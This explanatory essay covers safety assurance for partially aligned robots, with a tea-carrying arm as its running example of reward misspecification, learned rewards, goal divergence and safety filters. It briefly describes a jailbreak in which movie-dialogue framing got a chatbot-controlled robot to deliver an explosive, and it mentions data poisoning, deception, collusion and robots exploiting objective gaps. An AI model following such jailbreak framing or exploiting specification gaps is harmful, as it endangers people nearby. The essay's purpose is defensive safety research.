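# Safety of partially aligned robots: what can be assured when human and robot objectives differ

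## Partly aligned robots and what it means to assure their safety

A robot is partially aligned when the goal it acts on matches what people want from it only in some situations or respects. Safety assurance means establishing with evidence that a machine will behave acceptably. Engineers state what the machine must do, check that these requirements are right, build it, and test whether it meets them. Industrial robotics long did this with little attention to goals because factories kept robots and people apart. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) pointed out that showing the separation works is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. Robots that cook, carry and lift for people at home cannot be kept apart from them, and their instructions leave out most of what matters.

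### The tea-carrying arm and the basic terms

Suppose a person sitting at a table with an open laptop asks an assistive arm mounted beside the table to bring a mug of hot tea quickly. The arm takes the shortest path, which runs above the keyboard. It touches nobody and the tea arrives on time, but a jolt could have spilled the tea and ruined the laptop.

The scene adapts an experiment from *Physical Interaction as Communication*, in which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) put ten people next to a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup and deliberately started the arm with the wrong objective. The arm failed to keep the cup upright in one task, carried it too high in another, and moved it over a laptop in a third. In earlier simulations, the robot at first gave weight only to path length, a feature named "velocity", so it went straight from start to goal.

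What the people concerned want from the robot, including what they never said, is the *intended objective*. Losey and colleagues write it as a reward:

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ lists measurable features of the motion, such as path length, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The vector $\theta$ gives the weight each feature should have, and the last term penalizes any effort $u_h$ the person spends pushing the arm. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot acts on a *specified objective*, whose weights are either an estimate of $\theta$ or numbers a programmer entered. The tea arm's specified objective gives weight to speed and none to distance from the laptop.

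The intended objective is harder to determine than it looks from the formula. The experimenters could not directly observe their participants' preferences either, so they chose the "true" weights themselves and showed each participant the desired motion beforehand.

A *policy* is the rule that turns situations into actions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The arm's *task policy* chooses motions in pursuit of the specified objective. A *constraint* is a condition the robot must keep at all times, whatever it would gain by breaking it, such as a limit on contact force against a hand. In the usual formulation, the policy maximises expected reward subject to $J_{c_i} \le \epsilon_i$,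 where each $J_{c_i}$ measures a cost and $\epsilon_i$ is its ceiling. Some ceilings in that literature apply to a total over a whole run, such as an electric car's energy use. Others apply at every time step, as a rule about hot tea above someone's lap must.

The terms *hazard* and *risk* come from engineering standards, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares. ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons and a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. By these definitions, a soaked laptop is not harm, because nobody gets hurt, and the arm's path over the keyboard is not a hazard, because the arm moved as designed. Two companion standards are broader. ISO 21448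 also covers hazards that arise from an insufficient specification, and UL 4600 counts property damage as a loss. A home robot needs the broader definitions, in which a hazard is any potential source of harm, with or without a fault, and harm includes damage to things people care about.

*Verification* establishes whether a system meets its specification. *Validation* establishes whether the specification is right, meaning that it meets the needs of the user, the developer or society (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). Suppose the specification requires the arm to stay under the force limit, slow down near the person, and otherwise arrive as soon as possible. A thousand trials without a breach would be good evidence that the arm meets this specification, but no evidence about the laptop, which the specification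 does not mention.

### What partial alignment is, and what it is not

An incomplete objective is not always dangerous. On an empty table, the straight path is exactly what the person wants, so the missing laptop term does no harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) states that a gap between the specified goal and the human one becomes a consequential defect when at least one policy that maximises the specified score falls outside the set of acceptable policies. Whether that happens depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available. The same arm running the same code has such a defect once there is a laptop on the table.

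Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that designers cannot fully close the gap between human and robot objectives, in theory or in practice. Someone has to decide who chooses the values, which values to include, how to follow them as they change, and how to encode them with all their exceptions. The argument is strong for robots that keep learning new skills across many homes, but weaker for one arm with one user, where the question of who decides mostly goes away. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that a system can achieve a narrow, well-specified objective under restricted conditions, and denies only that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use. The tea arm falls between these two cases because its task is narrow but anything might be lying on the table.

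Van Lier and colleagues also point out that, in either case, a more closely aligned robot is not automatically more acceptable. A robot arm tuned to its user's taste in speed, height and tilt would be very well aligned by most measures, but nobody should accept it if its objective has no term for a visiting toddler's hand.

A robot arm can spill tea on a laptop keyboard for several reasons, and misalignment is only one. If a motor fails and the arm drops the mug, the cause is a malfunction. If the arm gives weight to avoiding the laptop but its camera misjudges where the screen ends, the cause is incompetence. If an intruder sends the motion commands, the cause is an attack. The cause is misalignment when every part works, the request is honest, and the arm crosses the keyboard because nothing in its objective counts against doing so. Imagining an upgrade helps to distinguish misalignment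 from incompetence. A better camera would correct the misjudged edge, but it wouldn't help an arm whose objective ignores the laptop, and a faster motor would make that arm worse. Because these cases can look identical from outside, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* recommends tracing each failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before blaming the objective.

*Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) separates safety, which is robustness against harmful malfunctions in foreseeable and intended uses, from security, which is robustness against malicious influence. Its use of "malfunction" covers any unintended behaviour that causes harm or a plausible risk of it. The misaligned tea arm is malfunctioning in this sense, but under ISO 26262 it is working correctly. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether misalignment is a safety problem comes from using "malfunction"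 in different senses.

Baum also shows why calling a robot "aligned" requires saying what it is aligned with. In one thought experiment, designers align every household robot with a moral theory that everybody accepts. A family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but it leaves permanently to build wells for the world's poorest, because that is more important than groceries under the theory. The tea arm's intended objective therefore depends on what the people around it want, which may differ from what morality or the law requires.

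### The risks of a robot that takes any instruction

A robot arm with one task can go wrong in fairly few ways. A generalist robot acts on instructions in ordinary language and data from its cameras and other sensors, and may have to cook, clean and do repairs in the same afternoon. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides its risks into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

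A contextual hazard is one where safety depends on the situation as well as the robot's own physical state. Some of these hazards are physical, and the theory for handling them is mature. Engineers define a set of unsafe physical states (collisions, falls, excessive force) and design the controller to avoid them. This compact definition has supported decades of work with strong assurances. *Semantic safety* depends on what things are and mean. Sinha and colleagues give as examples serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. Nobody can list all such rules, and no existing state space captures both the geometry of a room and the meaning of what is in it.

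A robot carrying a mug over a laptop may leave generous clearance above the keyboard, and a collision checker would accept the path. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Schoellig, 2024) uses almost the same case, a cup of water moving over a laptop, to illustrate a constraint that people recognise as common sense but that methods for safe robot decision-making rarely include. The severity of the harm also depends on context. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) observes that a robot spilling water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling it in the house of a person who needs assistance.

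Sinha and colleagues treat physical and semantic safety as ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, judging whether an action is safe depends more on context, and more time passes between the mistake and the injury. For example, a blanket placed on a heater violates the safety constraint immediately but burns later. They consider it an open question whether one set of methods can cover the whole spectrum.

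Misalignment, in this taxonomy, is behaviour that violates the values of stakeholders or society even though the user meant well. It concerns whether the robot *should* do something, as opposed to whether it *could*. It can appear in three places:

- In the reasoning, when the plan itself ignores a norm. The arm's plan reads "cross above the laptop, shortest route".
- In the action, when the plan is fine and the movement is not. The plan goes round the laptop, but the arm swings the mug so hard that tea slops onto the person.
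- Between the two, when plan and movement disagree. The written plan goes round the laptop and the motion goes over it, or the arm does the right thing for a wrong internal reason.

A mismatch between plan and movement makes safety especially hard to assure, because a supervisor who reads the plan gets no warning. Action misalignment is a less clearly defined category. Sinha and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that crushes a bag of chips while picking it up. This is misalignment if the robot could have gripped more gently but its objective gave no weight to the chips, and incompetence if it had no gentler grip available. The crushed bag alone doesn't show which it was. The category also includes rude gestures, motion that merely feels unsafe to bystanders, power seeking, deception and collusion. The experiments they cite for deception and collusion are mostly on language models, so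 for robots these are possible risks more than established findings.

Adversarial actors misuse a robot's intended abilities or break into its software. Misuse ranges from idly testing the robot's limits to deliberately using it as a weapon. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a case in which researchers got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by framing their instructions as movie dialogue. Attackers can target the software during training, by poisoning the data, or during use, for instance by editing a caution sign out of the camera image.

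Other surveys classify safety problems by where in the system they arise. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) groups them by component: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and agentic systems. *From bits to atoms* (2026) uses four layers, from physical interaction up to cloud and data. Both schemes help engineers locate a fault or an entry point. They are less useful for a partially aligned robot, which can cause harm even when every component works correctly.

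### Why a safety claim depends on a specification

"The arm is safe" means that, to some level of confidence, the arm meets a stated specification under stated conditions, called the *operational design domain*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. All of that evidence is about whether the system meets the specification somebody wrote. Koopman and Widen find that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

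Driverless taxis in San Francisco show how that assumption fails. A taxi that meets a situation it cannot handle may stop where it is to avoid a crash, but it can then block a fire engine. City emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, a count the fire department later raised to 74, though none definitively led to injury. A tea arm with the rule "when unsure, stop" has the same flaw, because it could stop while holding a hot mug over someone's lap.

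Engineers can repair an omission in a specification once they know about it, but the problem is harder when they know the specification is incomplete and don't know where. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing about robots in a kitchen with a child, expect specifications of safe behaviour to have gaps that nobody can list in advance. Further testing against the same specification does not help find them, because the tests omit the same things. *Safe AI* (2022) calls the discrepancy between intended and specified functionality a "semantic gap". According to the paper, this gap makes the criteria for accepting the system deficient and reduces confidence that the statements in a safety case reflect the safety actually achieved.

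Learning makes safety harder to assure. Eder and colleagues reviewed draft guidance for collaborative robots that required the hardware, software, workplace and task to be final before deployment, so that experts could analyse the hazards. A robot that learns new tasks from its user after deployment cannot meet this requirement, because its tasks are not fixed in advance. Learned components also often lack a specification, as the textbook chapter *Safety* notes, so it may be unclear what a correct output would be. Even if someone adds a missing rule, such as "Keep the mug away from laptops", it works only if the robot arm recognises laptops. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) put the error rate of learned classifiers on common tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after many precautions.

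Koopman and Widen propose redefining safety as the satisfaction of a set of constraints, drawn from everyone a loss might affect, rather than the reduction of a single quantity of risk. They argue that totals hide outcomes people refuse to accept. For example, a vehicle fleet that halved road deaths overall but doubled pedestrian deaths would look like progress on net risk. The proposal also suits partially aligned robots, because people who disagree about how fast a robot should bring tea can still agree that it must not spill tea on anyone, and engineers can check that condition without settling the objective. However, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) states for robot manipulation, constraints block some unsafe actions without determining what the objective rewards. An arm rewarded for speed will therefore operate at the limit of what its constraints permit.

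### Three questions

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez take an older, stricter view. After surveying definitions of safe reinforcement learning, they settle on one that requires the agent to satisfy its constraints, its reward to match the true objective of the task, and humans to have a way to intervene. They add that an agent with the wrong objective cannot be safe, however good its algorithm. By that definition, no robot is safe if its objective differs from the true one in ways that matter, so its safety cannot be assured.

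The warning they quote from the mathematician Norbert Wiener is less absolute. If people use a machine whose operation they cannot interfere with effectively, Wiener wrote, they need to be certain that the goal they have built into it is the one they actually want. The demand for the right purpose is conditional on the lack of effective interference. Where people can interfere, or where constraints hold regardless of purpose, a machine with a partly wrong objective might still be acceptable. Whether it is depends on three questions:

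1. Does the robot keep its constraints?
2. Do the constraints cover the harms people care about?
3. Can people correct what is left?

Verification checks whether the robot keeps its constraints, and it is the only part of assurance where mathematical proof is sometimes possible. Much of the engineering goes into safety filters, which check each proposed action and change it only when it would lead towards harm. Validation checks whether the constraints cover the relevant harms. A proof about the arm's motion cannot supply a missing rule about laptops, so the evidence for coverage has to come from people, incidents and knowledge of what objects are for.

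Correction has to handle whatever the constraints miss, which requires someone to notice in time and be able to act. The user of an assistive arm may have limited strength or no free hand, and a mug can tip before anyone reaches the stop button. Engineers use the term residual risk for the potential for harm that remains after all protective measures.

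## How the objective a robot is given departs from what people want

The objective a robot is given can differ from the intended one in several ways. An engineer may leave a feature out of the objective. A reward learned from examples may give arbitrary scores to anything the examples did not contain. A user may request something with a mistaken idea of how the robot will do it. A robot that learns on its own may set goals nobody asked for. When several people want different things, no single objective can match them all.

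Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a wrong objective does more harm as systems become more capable. People give more capable systems more consequential work, and those systems are also better at exploiting gaps between the specified and the intended goal. Hadfield-Menell calls the result *overoptimisation*, meaning behaviour that scores well on the specified objective and badly on the true one.

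### Features left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when omitting something a person values from a robot's objective harms the person. In their model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The person values all of them, so the person's utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. The robot maximises a *proxy* $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. All the attributes draw on one limited resource, represented by a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute. Once the resource runs out, raising one attribute means lowering another, though no attribute $s_i$ can fall below its floor $b_i$. Given enough time, the robot pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

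If this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resource to increase a rewarded attribute and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

An omitted attribute can reach its floor without disaster, so the main theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that for every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Suppose this condition holds and a continuous proxy increases with each attribute it includes but omits at least one other. Then for any level $u$, however low, there is a threshold $B$ such that, if the floor of an omitted attribute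 lies below $B$, complete optimisation eventually reduces the person's utility to $u$ or lower. The converse also holds. If the compactness condition fails, there is some proxy, and some path that pushes it to its limit, for which utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

A robot that keeps optimising a proxy that omits some valued attributes must eventually leave the set of states worth at least $u$ to the person, whatever algorithm it runs. The argument resembles the one about floors. Even at the feasible state in that set with the highest proxy score, the robot can raise the score by lowering an omitted attribute a little more and spending the resource on a rewarded one, so the highest scores lie outside the set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community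 well-being. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and optimising each pair eventually left the user worse off than at the start.

For the tea arm, suppose the person values speed, steadiness and distance from the laptop. These compete, because a faster motion spills more tea and a wider detour takes longer. The three attributes share a budget of 100 units. If $x_i$ is the number of units allotted to attribute $i$, its value is $s_i = \ln x_i$, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The person's utility is the sum of the three values, but the arm's proxy is speed alone. The numbers below are invented, but the set-up meets the theorem's conditions.

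| Units for speed / steadiness / distance | Arm's score | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 45 / 45 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 99.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 4.6 | −4.6 |

Rewarding speed helps at first, because the arm starts out slower than the person wants. Utility peaks at the even split and then falls. Between the last two rows, the arm gains about 0.02 and the person loses 9.2. Lower floors would make the person's loss larger.

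### Two remedies, and how well they suit a small robot

One remedy in the paper is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value while the robot optimises the rest. If the proxy scores the rewarded attributes as the person would, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain for the person. The rule can be very restrictive. An arm that starts at 10/45/45 could not speed up, because steadiness and distance take up the other 90 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the rule is also hard to implement, because the robot must avoid disturbing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Work on impact minimisation tries to avoid this problem by restricting changes to the world in general.

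The other remedy lets the person replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. On its own this guarantees nothing. In the worst case the robot gains a sliver of a rewarded attribute while destroying a great deal of an unmentioned one, and the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. A guarantee requires the robot to be *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices an unmentioned attribute only to gain on a rewarded one. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and it must not hinder the updates. The person then rewards the $J$ attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of shared resource:

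$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

For the arm, the sensitivity of attribute $i$ is $1/x_i$. At the start, speed has a sensitivity of 1/10 and the other two attributes have 1/45, so the person should reward speed. Once speed has as many units as either of the others, the guarantee no longer holds, and the person should reward something else or stop. Combining the two remedies works better. At each update, the person rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes while the robot holds the rest fixed, and the process converges on the best feasible state. This result requires the assumptions of both remedies.

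The theorem describes a robot that optimises without end, so it applies only in part to an arm with weak motors that moves for ten seconds at a time. The arm's top speed might stop it around the third row of the table, and it cannot drive anyone's utility down without limit. But it will still give up steadiness and distance wherever that saves time, as far as its motors allow. This is enough to ruin a laptop, because although weak motors limit what the arm can break by force, tipping a full mug takes very little.

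The model also makes the substantial assumption that every attribute always draws on the same shared budget. This fails when the table is empty, or when the mug has a lid that lets the arm speed up without spilling.

Regular updates have two weaknesses for the arm. The person can change the objective between deliveries but hardly during one, since a mug tips faster than anyone can react. The model also lets an attribute recover after it has fallen, whereas a spill can permanently damage a laptop. Updates should therefore work better against harm that builds up gradually, such as deliveries that get slightly rougher each week, than against a single spill. A hard limit raises the lowest value an attribute can take, which removes one of the theorem's conditions, but only if someone has thought of the attribute. Hadfield-Menell adds that missing features undermine a robot's judgement about when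 to depart from an order.

### Rewards learned from limited data

Learning a reward from examples spares the engineer from listing every feature by hand, but no set of examples covers every case. Hadfield-Menell treats overfitting, in which a learned model fits the noise in its training data, as an alignment problem. The specified goal is to score well on a finite dataset, but people want the model to score well on new data. For some learning methods, mathematicians have proved that the gap between the two scores closes as the dataset grows without limit. Those proofs are little help when the new data differ in kind from the training data.

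*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) simulates a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt to grass, and who never thinks of lava. In one version, the designer collects 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains (dirt, grass and the target), each described by 50 numbers, and fits a linear reward to them. The training map has no lava, but lava covers 5% of the test maps. The learned reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that maximises it may drive into the lava. More samples of grass would not correct that value. A robot arm that learned its reward from delivering tea across bare tables would likewise give an arbitrary value to carrying tea over a laptop.

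Their remedy, *inverse reward design*, treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one instead of as its definition. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

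Here $\tilde w$ holds the weights the designer wrote and $w^*$ the true ones. $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a trajectory $\xi$, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each trajectory for a robot with the written reward. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

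In this formula, $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature list that the written reward produces in training, $P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$, and $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the alternatives the designer could have written. Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly is usually impractical because every alternative requires solving a planning problem. The researchers either approximate it from a sample of alternatives or treat the written reward as a set of demonstrations.

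Suppose the arm's two features are path length and time spent above a laptop. On bare tables the time above a laptop is always zero, so its weight drops out of everything except the prior. The designer's zero is therefore no evidence that laptops don't matter. The robot then draws several weight vectors $w_i$ from this distribution and chooses the trajectory with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_{w_i} w_i^\top \phi(\xi)$$

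If some of the sampled rewards penalise laptops heavily, the arm goes round them. Planning with the average reward would not have this effect, because averaging discards the uncertainty.

In the simulations, this approach kept the robot out of lava far more reliably than taking the reward literally, even when the robot had no lava detector and worked from raw observations. It also helped when two sensors that had given matching readings in training gave conflicting readings about which cells were the target. Every method did worse when the designer defined the reward on a terrain classifier's output, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target.

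Worst-case planning avoids unfamiliar good things along with bad ones. A robot might avoid a giant pot of gold, to use the researchers' example, and a tea arm might refuse to cross a new tablecloth. The prior must also include something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only linear rewards, and they note that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain, probably no linear reward would fit. The error model is also simple and doesn't account for a designer who repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. If the engineer had tested the arm with a laptop on the table and not minded the route, this would count as evidence under the formula that crossing laptops is fine.

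*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and chooses a stated reward that produces approximately optimal behaviour under the true one in training. A designer who is wrong about how the robot works may not be able to choose such a reward.

### Goals stated under a false belief about the robot

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a robot that can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it, so any reward that looks right to the supervisor makes the robot press the unsafe switch. They use this example to prove that in some cases no single reward produces the wanted behaviour both in the person's understanding of the robot and in reality. Inverse reward design looks for such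 a reward, so it must fail in those cases.

The example depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would have worked in both cases. So the theorem does not imply that every false belief makes a reward fail, and it suggests rewarding outcomes where possible. In practice, people often reward steps as well. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that people build their own strategies for solving a task into the rewards they write.

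They argue that the person's expectations about what will happen do carry over from the person's picture of the robot to reality. They represent an expectation as a set of states with a limit on how often the robot should visit them, for example "never" for the space above a keyboard. A reward is misspecified if any policy that is optimal for the robot breaks an expectation. They assume that the person's picture of the robot is known. Their algorithm lists the states that no optimal behaviour would visit in that picture, which the person may want to forbid, and the states that every optimal behaviour would visit, which the person may want as goals. It then looks for a policy that the real robot can follow and that respects both lists, and asks the person only about the items that prevent such a policy.

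On simulated grids of 9 to 144 cells, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average and guaranteed that the final policy broke no expectation. A modified version of inverse reward design broke about one to six expectations on average. The comparison put inverse reward design at a disadvantage, because the modified version skipped the probabilistic inference, gave fixed rewards to everything on the two lists, and could not ask questions.

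False beliefs also distort plain requests, even when no reward function is involved. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a household robot that is asked for a cup of tea and uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The user wants good leaves and offers a plan to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea, not knowing that the robot cannot climb ladders. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned when some sequence of actions achieves it without achieving the true goal. "Make tea" is misaligned because the robot can do it with poor leaves.

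The robot can still use the impossible plan by simulating it in the user's picture of the world to see where it would end, with the tea made, the good leaves used and the ladder moved. The true goal must lie among these facts, so the robot can ask about the ones it cannot achieve together. It can ask whether the user would mind tea made without water, whereas "is that all you need?" would not work because nobody remembers to specify that tea should contain water. On the tea problem the algorithm asked 4.2 questions on average. It needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems, because the robot could already achieve everything the user expected. In the Blocksworld problems, where the list of possible goals was short, it saved very little. No people took part in these tests, and the program looked up each answer in the problem's true goal.

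### Goal state divergence

Instead of asking the person more questions, a designer can change the room. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, first measure how far the robot's result could be from what the person expects. They describe a state by the facts that are true in it. *Goal state divergence* is the set of facts that hold in one final state but not the other:

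$$\mathcal{GSD} = s^H \,\Delta\, s^R$$

The state $s^H$ is where the person's expected plan ends according to the person's beliefs, and $s^R$ is where the robot's plan actually ends. Suppose the person expects the mug to be within reach, the keyboard dry and the mug on its coaster, but the robot achieves only the first. The divergence then contains the two unmet facts, that the keyboard is dry and that the mug is on its coaster. The measure gives every fact equal weight, so a missing coaster counts as much as a ruined laptop. It also depends only on final states, so moving the mug over the keyboard without spilling does not affect it unless the designer adds a fact such as "the mug has passed over the keyboard".

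Usually nobody knows exactly which plan the person has in mind, so Sikes and colleagues bound the number of differing facts. The upper bound $\mathcal{GD}^\uparrow$ is the largest divergence over every plan that would work in the person's model and every plan that would work in the robot's. The lower bound $\mathcal{GD}^\downarrow$ is the smallest:

$$\mathcal{GD}^\downarrow \;\le\; |\mathcal{GSD}| \;\le\; \mathcal{GD}^\uparrow$$

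A planning program can compute upper and lower bounds on the number of differences between the final state the person expects and the one the robot produces. It finds a plan for the person's model, then one for the robot's, and compares the resulting states fact by fact. If every match carries a very large penalty, the solution with the lowest total penalty is the one with the most mismatches, which gives the upper bound. Penalizing mismatches instead gives the lower bound. If the upper bound is zero, the robot's final state cannot surprise the person, whichever plan the person expects and whichever plan the robot follows.

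In one example, a person asks a greenhouse robot to water plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering can. The robot uses a hose, water shatters the hot lamps, and the greenhouse catches fire. The person never thought of the hose because they did not know the robot could use one. The designer could prevent this by removing the hose. For the tea arm, the designer could keep the laptop on another table.

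The algorithm searches for the smallest set of changes that brings both bounds under chosen limits. It tries one change, then two, and so on, each time looking for changes that bring the lower bound to zero and then checking the upper bound. Because the upper bound covers every possible plan, including absurd ones, the search can require more change than necessary. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse would probably be enough in practice, but the robot could still fetch it, so only removing it lowers the upper bound.

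Sikes and colleagues tested the method on five standard planning domains, creating each human model by deleting five facts from the robot's starting state. In Blocksworld, the method found a suitable set of changes in 72 to 118 seconds, compared with 387 to 454 seconds for a search through all possible changes. The gain was smaller in a package-delivery domain, at about 30 seconds compared with 50. These results cover only computing time. The researchers built each problem so that a solution existed, and the tests involved no people or physical robots. The method also requires a correct model of what the person believes, which is much easier to get for a worker who knows a robot's previous version than for a visitor who has never seen one.

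### Goals the robot sets itself

An *open-ended learning* robot has no assigned task. Its software rewards novelty, surprise or growing competence, so it explores and sets its own practice goals. Designers hope it will already have the skills people later ask for. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, point out that such a robot might also search a personal bag, break fragile objects while handling them or enter a forbidden room. A tea-making arm practising overnight might push mugs off the table because it learns a lot from the results.

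One framework places a robot's desires between people's purposes and the goals the robot practices. A *purpose* is what a designer or user wants, such as having fruit sorted into containers. A *desire* is the robot's internal version of that purpose, stated without reference to any particular room. Designers build in some desires, called *needs*, and the robot learns others, called *missions*, from its users. A *goal* is the form a desire takes in one setting, such as having bananas in a particular basket. A purpose and a desire are aligned when they correspond to the same physical states in every setting.

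A robot's objective can also depart from what people want if the robot learns the wrong mission, or if it learns the right mission but connects it to the wrong states. For example, an arm with the mission "drinks within reach" might count a mug balanced on a laptop's lid as success.

Baldassarre and colleagues have not tested the framework on a robot, but they work through an imagined case. A user gives a robot the purpose of visiting people during the day. The robot also visits them at night while they sleep, because nothing in its purpose discourages this. The user then adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of 1 for recharging at night, so a night when the robot does both gives a mission score of −9. The purposes are still incomplete because nothing discourages the robot from recharging during the day, when it should be visiting. Adding up scores also lets rewards offset penalties.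 As an alternative, the framework can rank desires strictly, so that the robot must fully satisfy desires such as not hurting people before any other desire influences its behaviour.

### Several people who want different things

The utility $U$ in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model belongs to one person, and they leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Baldassarre and colleagues allow many users with different purposes, and let priorities change with the time of day or when children or animals are nearby. Their proposed methods for choosing between desires include a strict ranking and a random choice weighted by priority. Both methods require priorities, but the framework does not determine whose purposes should come first.

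Suppose the laptop belongs to the seated person's daughter, who is at school. The parent wants the tea at once and accepts the risk, but the daughter would want the arm to go round the laptop. Even an arm with a complete and accurate record of what both people want would have to disappoint one of them. If the engineer gives the laptop a weight halfway between the weights they would each give it, the arm acts on an objective that neither of them holds. In the terms of *Expectation Alignment*, there may be no policy that meets both sets of expectations, and the best a robot can then do is recognise that there is none.

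## How a constraint layer limits a robot whatever its objective

The parent and the daughter disagree about the laptop, but neither wants the arm to hit anyone's hand. Engineers can enforce a condition like this without settling what the arm's objective should be, by putting a safety filter between the task policy and the motors. At each control step, the task policy or a person at a joystick proposes an action, and the filter either passes it on or replaces it with a safer one. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, review methods developed in separate research communities, including reachability analysis, control barrier functions and predictive control, and show that they share this structure.

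### Harmful states and states that lead to harm

A designer first marks out the *failure set*, the states that already count as harm. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) defines this set with a margin function $g(x)$ that is negative in exactly those states. For a tea-serving robot arm moving towards a hand, the state $x$ consists of the distance $d$ to the hand, in metres, and the speed $v$. Setting $g(x) = d$ makes failure begin at the surface of the hand. A designer who wants 10 cm of clearance would use $g(x) = d - 0.1$.

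An action can appear to break no constraint now and still make a later catastrophe unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Checking whether the present state is in the failure set is therefore not enough. Suppose the hand is 0.5 m away and the arm can slow down at 2 m/s². The arm needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop. At 1.0 m/s that is 0.25 m, which leaves a margin of 0.25 m. At 1.5 m/s it is 0.56 m, so the arm will hit the hand whatever it does next, even though it hasn't touched anything yet.

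A *safe set* excludes such doomed states. It contains no failure states, and from every state in it, some available action keeps the robot in the set, so a robot that starts there can stay there indefinitely. Finding a safe set is easy, since an arm that never moves cannot cause a collision in a static room, but finding a large one is harder. Hsu and colleagues call the largest possible one the *maximal safe set*.

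Reachability analysis finds this set with a *safety value function*, which solves a version of the Bellman equation from dynamic programming:

$$V(x) = \min\left\{ g(x),\ \max_{u} V(f(x,u)) \right\}$$

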